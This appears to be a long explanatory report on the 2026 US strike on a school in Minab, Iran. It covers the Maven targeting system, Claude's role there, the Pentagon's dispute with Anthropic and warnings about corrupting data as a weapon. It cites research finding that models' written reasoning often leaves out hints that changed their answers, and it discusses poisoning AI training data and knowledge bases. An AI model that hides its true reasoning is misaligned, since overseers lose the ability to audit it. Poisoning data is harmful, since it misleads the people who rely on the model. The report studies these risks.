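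If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to compare a target with recent images and a public map, a thousand targets would take 250 hours. Ten people could finish in 25 hours each, or about three working days, while one person would need more than six weeks. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and nobody has said that CENTCOM's team, before it was cut, would have reviewed every target. Still, ten people could plausibly have checked the first day's list in the time available, and one person could not have.

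A former Pentagon official went too far in telling the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The database had been wrong for years when Hegseth took office, and the analyst's note went astray in 2019. The cuts removed people whose job was to find such errors, but they did not create this one.

### Maven's part in the vetting

After an extensive assault was ordered in the last days of February, staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. According to Erfan's summary, they used Maven to cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Investigators named overreliance on AI as one of the causes.

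The officials trace the target to an entry in a database and do not describe a computer-vision model mislabelling the school as a barracks. This differs from the usual picture of automation bias, because staff apparently had no wrong label to accept. Instead, some of them seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or the software had checked the record. Older tools carry less of this risk, because nobody expects a spreadsheet of coordinates to flag errors.

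Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first statement fairly describes what software suppliers normally promise. But it means that CENTCOM staff were relying on Maven for something Palantir says it was never meant to do. Either their training did not make this clear or they were too rushed to remember it.

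After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause, so this is not as close to an admission as Erfan suggests, but it does suggest that Palantir considered an automatic check technically possible. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want a similar check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. Such checks take little effort and are probably worth having. However, they might lead more officers to assume that the software has already checked the target, and CNN's account suggests that commanders in a hurry can ignore software warnings as easily as human ones.

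### Approval, launch and aftermath

After vetting, planners chose the Tomahawk and a commander approved the strike. An estimate of civilian harm would not have helped much at this stage if it treated the building as part of a military base. The approving officer would probably have seen a finished entry with no sign of a school. A congressional hearing in September covered, among other subjects, how much real control an officer has in that position.

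On the morning of the strike, staff were sending the children home and parents were arriving to collect them, so anyone watching live video of the site might have seen that something was wrong. No public account mentions such surveillance. It is the least realistic of the checks that could have saved the school, because it would be hard to provide for every fixed target in an opening attack with hundreds of them.

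Iranian news reports apparently prompted the review after the strike, which found the mistake. An official told the Associated Press that the military knew it had struck the area but needed time to verify that a school was among the buildings. Without the Iranian reports, staff might well have recorded the building's collapse as a success.

### Whether AI caused the strike

Erfan's article lists overreliance on AI as one of three failures, although its headline says that the Pentagon blames AI. Others had blamed the technology much earlier. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Blaming the technology has some support. Officials involved in the review reportedly named overreliance themselves. Maven also allowed a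 reduced staff to process a very large list of targets in a few days. A slower process might have forced commanders to drop some targets or given somebody time to look at them.

On the other reading, an outdated record and missing reviewers caused the strike, and the software only sped up the process. In March, sources told The Washington Post that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. US forces have made similar mistakes without Maven. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

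The second reading has better evidence. Several news organisations with different sources have reported the stale record, while the claim of overreliance comes mainly from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Some of those officials may have had reason to prefer a cause that reflects badly on a contractor. The strike also seems much less likely with a correct record than without Maven, since planners could have taken the same coordinates from the database themselves and given them to the ship.

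The campaign's speed may have affected the number of deaths more than it affected the choice of target. Iran closed its schools an hour before the missiles arrived, so the same mistake a day later would probably have destroyed an empty building. A campaign that struck fewer targets on its first morning might have left this target until the next day. But the base was near the Strait of Hormuz and belonged to the Guard's navy, so it could have been among the first targets even on a short list. The opening attack of the 2003 Iraq war also hit hundreds of targets in a day, without Maven. The software made a fast campaign easier, but people decided to strike so many targets at once.

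### The duty to verify an old record

Article 57 of the 1977 protocol, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The law sets no age limit for the records they use. A ten-year-old file on a bridge may be adequate because bridges rarely change use, but buildings often do. How much checking an old file needs therefore depends on the kind of object it describes, how easily the attacker can get newer evidence, and what the attacker would lose by waiting.

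The case for checking the Minab building was strong on each of these points. The target was a former military building in a city, and the United States had access to years of satellite images showing the building's new use. Unlike a missile launcher, the building could not drive away or fire, so CENTCOM could probably have left it until the next day with little disadvantage.

The law also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a place such as a school is civilian to presume that it is. This helps only if the attacker recognises the doubt. A planner who reads "military compound" in an official database may have none, and commanders are generally entitled to rely in good faith on intelligence from their own agencies. This is the best defence for the officers involved, but CNN's report undermines it, because officials who had been told to re-vet the list could no longer assume that it was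 sound. Individual responsibility depends heavily on how far down the chain of command those messages went, which is not public.

General Caine has described months and sometimes years of planning, which leaves time for many 15-minute checks. This weakens a possible defence that nobody can recheck a thousand targets on the eve of a surprise attack. The shortage of reviewers was also the Pentagon's own decision, and it would be strange to excuse a military for being unable to verify targets after it dismissed the people who do that work.

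Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) argued on 12 March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In the same statement, Sarah Yager, the organisation's Washington director, said that the violation could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". Amnesty International agreed that the United States had broken the law by failing to take precautions.

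The UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would use. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the mission described the school as clearly identifiable. In law, "indiscriminate" covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, even if the missile is precise. Crust News quotes the mission as finding that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". This finding is important because careless verification can put a state in breach of the law without anyone committing a war crime, which normally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. Evidence that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings would make recklessness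 easier to argue.

A White House spokesperson replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing what it called the council's anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. In its report, the mission also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity. In the responses reported by the Associated Press, neither the White House nor the State Department gave an alternative account of how the missiles came to hit the school.

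### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after the preliminary assessment. Officials expected it to take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike, according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. On 19 May, Cooper told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

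The investigation was still open in July. An official told CNN that the matter needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. But CNN found that by early July the Pentagon had not requested the standard intelligence review. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also reported this delay. Another official, quoted by Crust News, said that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation" and blocked others from looking into it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the failures lay in years of neglected intelligence records, the intelligence review was the obvious way to examine them. CENTCOM, which ordered the strike, also commissioned the investigation and was reviewing its findings.

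In March six Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the strike. More than 120 congressional Democrats also wrote to Hegseth to ask how the military was limiting civilian casualties and what part AI played in selecting targets. On 13 July lawmakers again called on the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the school strike and the cuts to civilian protection.

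Hegseth said in June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". On 15 October Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told staff it would not appear before the midterm elections on 3 November, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), the report finds that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI contributed to the attack. By comparison, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operation in less than a month. As of early December 2026, nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon has apparently still not published the report.

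## Claude inside Maven and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Pentagon had six months to remove it, so US forces went to war using software that the government was about to label a security risk. The lawsuits that followed revealed much about how Claude runs on military networks, but very little about what it did in the war.

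### What a language model adds

A large language model is software trained on text such as books, websites and computer code to answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, told Katrina Manson that language models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. According to CSIS, he also said they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

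Suppose computer vision has marked heavy lorries at forty warehouses along the Iranian coast over several weeks. An analyst could ask in plain English which warehouses receive lorries mainly at night and lie near known launch sites. The model might name two, summarise the reports on each and draft options, such as watching them, sending a drone for a closer look or striking. The same work could take a person hours. But with forty warehouses and weeks of data, a few will fit almost any pattern by chance, and the analyst can't tell from a fluent answer whether these two are among them.

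Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects the model to Maven's data. In systems of this kind, the platform typically finds records relevant to a question, passes them to the model with the question, and displays the answer. The quality of the answer therefore depends on the records as well as the model. If the platform misses an important report, even an excellent model will answer without it.

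CSIS names three AIP tools from Palantir's unpublished documentation. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build and test functions that run on a language model. Maven's feature for sharing intelligence with allies also includes a policy library that runs on a language model. CSIS calls the approval process for such sharing notoriously slow, so automating part of it could save a lot of time with less danger to civilians than automating part of targeting.

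Palantir's demonstrations suggest how these tools might work in a headquarters. In a 2023 video of features Palantir was still planning, an analyst asks an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. In March 2026 the company described an assistant that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Neither example is evidence of what CENTCOM's staff did in Iran.

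### Claude's head start on classified networks

Maven runs on classified networks, where far fewer language models were available than Palantir offers its commercial customers. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, and in November 2024 Palantir announced that it would offer Claude there through AIP. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

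This head start left Maven dependent on one supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the negotiations with Anthropic, later said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work.

### Reports of Claude's role in Iran

The Washington Post published the best-known account of Claude's part in the strikes. It reported in March that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied coordinates. The report does not establish which of these tasks Claude did. The coordinates, for example, more likely came from sensors or existing target files than from a language model. Capital Brief's summary of the report also attributes the targeting and prioritisation to Maven.

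The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites The Guardian's claim that Palantir's system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If a model drafts the legal case for a strike, a hurried lawyer may review the draft instead of the evidence. But the claim describes what the system can do, and no public evidence shows that CENTCOM's lawyers relied on it in the Iran war.

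Some analysts think these reports exaggerated Claude's importance. In an article for Forecast International, Vincent Carchidi calls Claude "a significant add-on to Maven, but not a necessary component". He cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude coordinates Maven's other modules, and the historian Kevin Baker, who points out that the software for combining data and assessing damage is older than large language models. On this view, Maven would work without Claude, but users would have to do more steps by hand. Carchidi also writes that Claude does not directly recommend targets.

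The argument about age is sound, since Maven was finding targets before Claude was added, but a late addition can still have a large role. Carchidi's claim that Claude did not recommend targets contradicts the natural reading of the Post's report. He admits that his picture of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative, while the Post had sources who apparently knew the system, so neither account settles whether Claude recommended targets.

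Officials have confirmed that the military used Claude in the war, but not what Claude did. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had discussed replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. In September Michael said that Maven had moved to other models, which confirms that it had been using Anthropic's. A federal appeals court wrote in April that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with various military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

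No official has publicly confirmed that Claude suggested or ranked targets. Anthropic cannot confirm this either. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company cannot see the military's prompts and has no direct view of how the military uses its model. The prompts and answers would probably settle the question if the Pentagon kept them, but it has not released any.

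### Convincing mistakes

A language model can sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. For example, it may state that an intercepted call came from a certain building when no report supports this. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that normal training and testing encourage such errors, because most tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for answering "I don't know". Software can help by linking each statement to the record behind it, but somebody still has to read the record.

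Errors in a source record are harder to catch than errors in a summary of it. If a model had accurately summarised the outdated file on the compound in Minab, it would have described a military site, and an analyst who compared the summary with the file would have found no mistake. The summary might also have left out the record's age, which was the most important warning sign in that case. No public account indicates that Claude handled the Minab file. A language model might have helped by pointing out that the file conflicted with the 2019 note recording changes at the site, but only if it had access to that note.

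The reasoning behind a model's answer is also difficult to audit. An engineer can check an ordinary calculation of a drone's flight time line by line. Nobody can yet do this for a language model's answer, which comes from billions of numbers set during training. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39 percent. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an officer who reads a model's explanation of why a building is a target cannot assume that the explanation shows how the model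 reached its answer.

Two of the appeals judges raised the same problem in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that it was "still unpredictable". They treated this as a possible reason to distrust Anthropic, but it applies equally to its competitors, so replacing Claude does not solve the problem. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

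According to the California court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the model's answers with human ones. Such tests can estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but they can't show whether a particular answer is wrong, so officers still have to check the answers they get. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Post that humans need to check such output "when the stakes are life and death".

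People may check the model's output less carefully as they rely on it for more of the thinking. David Leslie, an ethics professor at Queen Mary University of London, uses the term "cognitive off-loading" for the detachment people can feel from a strike when a machine has done the thinking. RUSI's researchers warn that generative models may also handle nuanced military policy poorly. This could matter for rules of engagement, for instance, where a small exception can decide whether a strike is permitted.

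### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon used Claude under restrictions for more than a year before disputing them. By January 2026 the terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

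In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

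Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not offer enough protection. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

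The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, and wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said the department had misunderstood the episode, and Amodei told officials before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation.

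Both sides took reasonable bargaining positions. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier whose permission it might need in the middle of an operation, and a company may refuse to sell its product for a job it considers the product unfit for. In an ordinary contract dispute, the Pentagon would simply have bought another company's model.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. He also threatened to get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

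Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on the system that the government would use its powers to keep Claude if Amodei tried to withdraw it.

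Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added restrictions on surveillance after heavy criticism. If so, the Pentagon was willing to accept at least some limits of the kind Anthropic wanted. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

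### Two laws and two rulings

The government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. One law, passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged that designation before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other, a 2018 procurement law, defines risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges to designations made under it.

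Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a risk. The undisputed evidence contradicted Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. It showed that once the military has a Claude model on its systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own.

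Lin also pointed to the government's conduct. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to press reports cited in her order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model. It is hard to believe that officials would deal this way with a company they seriously suspected of planning sabotage.

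The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main opinion. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that a supplier might "manipulate" a product to deny its functions, even with good motives. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". He also found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

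Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", it requires deliberate deception. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are mostly consistent about the technology. Anthropic could not have switched off the Claude that CENTCOM was using in Iran. But a military that needs the next version depends on the company that trains it, which can change how that version behaves. This dependence is a good reason to use several suppliers, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because every company that trains its own models has the same power. The majority's reading is in force, though Henderson's seems better suited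 to a law about threats to supply chains.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so Anthropic has won one case but remains excluded under the other.

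### ChatGPT, Grok and the end of Claude in Maven

By December 2026 the Pentagon had, by its own account, removed Claude from Maven. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" and that the move was about 90 percent complete across all classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The South Korean news site iNews24, which drew on the BBC's reporting, said the Pentagon had missed its original target of the end of August because Claude was built into so many systems.

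Nobody has published the date when Maven switched from Claude to another model. Stanley said on 17 March that it would take more than a month to begin the transition, and the heaviest bombing ended on 7 April, so Claude was almost certainly still in Maven throughout the first 38 days of the war. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It is unclear which model Maven's users had when the strikes resumed in July.

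Michael named two of the replacements, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". Google has also agreed to supply its technology for classified networks, but no public source confirms that its Gemini model runs in Maven. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, which is separate from Maven, at the end of August. A model's availability on that portal does not mean that targeting staff use it.

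Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If he is right, Claude was less essential than the Post's sources suggested, or the other models had become good enough to do the same work. But Sankar wants customers to believe that Palantir can swap models easily, and Michael wants to show that the ban did no harm. Neither has released figures comparing the models' speed or accuracy in Maven.

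Claude may not return to Maven even if Anthropic wins its remaining case. Lin's order struck down the government's penalties but left the Pentagon free to choose its AI supplier.

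## The warning that corrupting data could become a military strategy

Whichever language model runs in Maven, its answers depend on the data that reaches it. On 19 November, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) warned on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that enemies might exploit this. Probasco also wrote the CSET study of the US Army's exercises with Maven. Their article, *The Data Is the Target*, argues that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes possible "data corruption as a military strategy", which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They cite Maven's role in targeting decisions in Iran as an example of how far such analysis has spread, and add that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems.

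Homeland Security Newswire, an online news service, reported Maven's use in Iran and gave the same warning that month. Its text overlaps so closely with Lawfare's that it is safer to count the two as one warning, though it is unclear whether the Newswire took its text from Lawfare. Neither text provides new evidence about the strikes. Bresnick and Probasco link to The Washington Post's March report for Maven's role in Iran.

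The warning is a prediction. No public evidence shows that Iran or anyone else has corrupted the data in Maven, and the record behind the Minab strike was out of date, not falsified.

### From reliance on data to attacks on civilian records

The argument for taking the danger seriously is that armies rely on AI that draws on very large datasets, and much of this data comes from civilians and companies. Falsifying it may take fewer resources than hiding from an enemy or fighting one, so civilian data becomes worth attacking.

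To protect a warehouse full of anti-ship missiles, Iran could make it look like a food depot rather than spend months digging a tunnel or try to shoot down the drones overhead. Without breaking into an American computer, its agents might post a business listing, invent delivery records and carry phones to the site each morning as if arriving for a shift. American software that combined satellite images with phone locations and web pages might then rank the warehouse lower, or an analyst might drop it from the target list.

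Data can also be corrupted long before anyone asks about a particular building. Data poisoning usually means corrupting the material a model is trained on. The Israeli think tank INSS (2026) also applies the term to corrupting ready-made models and the knowledge bases that AI systems draw on. It calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability because the victim need not see the falsehood. Propaganda works only if somebody reads or watches it, but a poisoned source can mislead an analyst who sees only the answer an AI system gives much later.

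Corrupted data could reach a military headquarters because armies use commercial models. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI in military surveillance and targeting, points out that companies train such models on public and private data before armed forces adapt them. A false page on the open web could in principle become training data for a model that an officer later consults. Developers filter their training data, though, and experiments are a better guide than this reasoning to how much false text would be needed to corrupt a model.

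### Outside data on both sides of the war

Maven takes in data that the US military does not control, such as social media posts and phone locations. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation in New York, reports that the platform also accepts third-party data and that a 2024 agreement with Palantir covers bringing outside vendors into Maven.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that American planners increasingly depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations and follow an enemy's messages. It warns that AI-generated material could drown out genuine information. But following public opinion is different from choosing targets, and the public record does not show how much weight a targeting cell gives to a social media post. A post presumably counts for very little when the target is a missile launcher in the open, because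 a radar image is much better evidence. Outside data may count for more when analysts need to know who uses a building, since a satellite cannot see inside.

There is some evidence of Iran using such data too. According to *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026), two senators publicised reports of an adversary using commercial location data against US forces in the Middle East. The data were probably the positions of individual phones, which advertising systems collect and data brokers sell, often with weak checks on the buyer. CENTCOM confirmed that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using the data to target or watch its personnel, but it did not name a country. Sherman thinks it was probably Iran, and otherwise China or Russia. That is a sensible inference, but a threat report does not establish that anyone used the data to carry out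 an attack.

Chinese companies also advertised their ability to expose American movements. One of them, MizarVision, used AI to combine Western and Chinese data into a catalogue of aircraft, missile defences and other activity at US bases. It said that before the war it had quickly located American equipment and worked out the refuelling patterns of aircraft carriers. These are the company's own claims, and Sherman suggests that China could pass such information to other governments, but doesn't say that it did.

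Bresnick and Probasco write that Iran reportedly used commercial AI models "to find and target U.S. bases". They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), but the closest case in that report concerns ships. A user whom Anthropic linked to Iran had Claude collect public information and develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built software to compile "targeting handbooks". The material included ship and aircraft transponder codes, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. It also included a roster of American personnel that the user took from the captions of public military photographs.

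Anthropic could see what the user asked for, so its account is good evidence of an attempt, but it does not mention any attack that used the handbooks. The security company Recorded Future, in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield. It attributes Iran's main military successes to older methods, such as firing missiles and drones in large numbers. Iran evidently found outside data useful, but little evidence suggests that its forces depended on it.

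The handbooks show why civilian data might become worth corrupting. The US Navy could broadcast false transponder signals to mislead a few Iranian analysts who use such data. But merchant ships use the same kind of signals to avoid collisions, so false positions in a crowded strait could endanger tankers and their crews.

### Attacks on data centres, databases and radars

In the first days of the war, Iranian drones also struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. Such sites serve banks, shops and public offices as well as any military customers. The attacks are strong evidence that an army may consider commercial computing worth hitting. They are much weaker evidence for a strategy of corrupting data. Falsified data helps an attacker only while its owner still trusts it, whereas the owner of a burning data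 centre knows at once that something is wrong and can turn to copies elsewhere.

Other operations in the war also aimed to delete data rather than falsify it. On 11 April a group calling itself Ababil of Minab attacked Vyncs, an American service that tracks customers' vehicles by GPS. Recorded Future thinks Iran's intelligence ministry was probably behind the group, which reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for listing and deleting databases. The script was built to erase vehicle locations, even though they would have been an obvious thing to falsify.

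American forces also preferred destruction to corruption. Their strikes on 1 September appeared to concentrate on radars and other equipment that Iran uses to find ships, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 1, 2026* (2026). The next day's *Iran Update, September 2, 2026* (2026) cited reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had plans to sabotage undersea internet cables, although it was unclear whether Iran could do so effectively. Outsiders would find corrupted data much harder to notice than a bombed radar, so the public record probably understates how often data is corrupted. Still, the known attacks by either side on the other's data have mostly stolen or destroyed it.

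Iran's clearest use of falsehood was in propaganda. In the first two weeks, AI-generated pictures and videos showed American facilities burning, missiles hitting Tel Aviv and, in a fake satellite view, damage to a US base in Bahrain. They were aimed at the public, but software that collects images from social media would collect them too, and a fake satellite image of a damaged base could distort an assessment of a strike. CENTCOM could check the Bahrain image by telephoning the base, but Iran would find it much harder to check a fake image of damage to one of its own remote sites if its communications were down.

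### Cheaper than hiding or fighting?

Some American writers want the United States to corrupt its enemies' data. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, argues for covertly poisoning the training data of adversaries' AI systems to gain "a decisive asymmetric advantage" in future wars. The method is attractive because a long-range missile costs millions of dollars and destroys one target, while a single false pattern in a recognition model could affect every image the model examines.

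However, the comparison leaves out most of the costs. Publishing a false web page is cheap, but getting it into the dataset that an enemy's analysts use may require years of espionage, and the enemy may replace the model in the meantime. The cost also depends on what the attacker wants to falsify. A false business listing costs nothing, but giving a warehouse the heat, traffic and deliveries of a working food depot means sending real lorries there every day.

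Defenders can also compare sources. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of falsifying any one feed. If three feeds are independent, the chance of falsifying all three is one in a thousand. If all three get their information from the same company, the chance is still one in ten. Maven's many sources are therefore a good defence only if users know where each feed's information originated.

Attackers can fake this independence. Anthropic found Russian state-media workers passing a story through a chain of outlets so that it appeared to be independently confirmed. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, under the names of fictitious journalists. Few real readers noticed the articles, which limits their power to persuade people, but a program that collects the pages may still count 70 sites as 70 sources. Investigators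 traced the whole network to a single account because the sites shared hosting, and a careful intelligence agency could run similar checks.

Faking agreement between different kinds of sensor is harder, because a false delivery record does not change a radar image. To deceive radar, infrared cameras and intercepted messages together, Iran would need something close to a traditional military deception, with decoys, real vehicles and scripted radio traffic. It might add false commercial data to such an effort, but the data alone would not be enough.

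Adding feeds makes it more likely that at least one is false. With ten independent feeds that each have a one in ten chance of being false, the probability is 65 percent. The staff are less likely to believe a falsehood when nine other feeds contradict it, but they will face contradictions more often and have to spend time resolving them. That delay may be enough for an attacker who mainly wants to slow a fast campaign. The attacker could also benefit if the staff stop trusting genuine information. Recorded Future notes that during the Iran war, people dismissed authentic New York Times pictures of pro-government crowds in Tehran as AI-generated.

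Attackers also struggle to tell whether a deception worked. If the warehouse is still standing after a month, the false records may have fooled CENTCOM, or CENTCOM may never have noticed the warehouse, or it may be watching to see where the lorries go. The Iranians might not learn that the deception had failed until the warehouse was bombed. A prudent commander would therefore dig the tunnel as well, so the false records would add to his work instead of reducing it.

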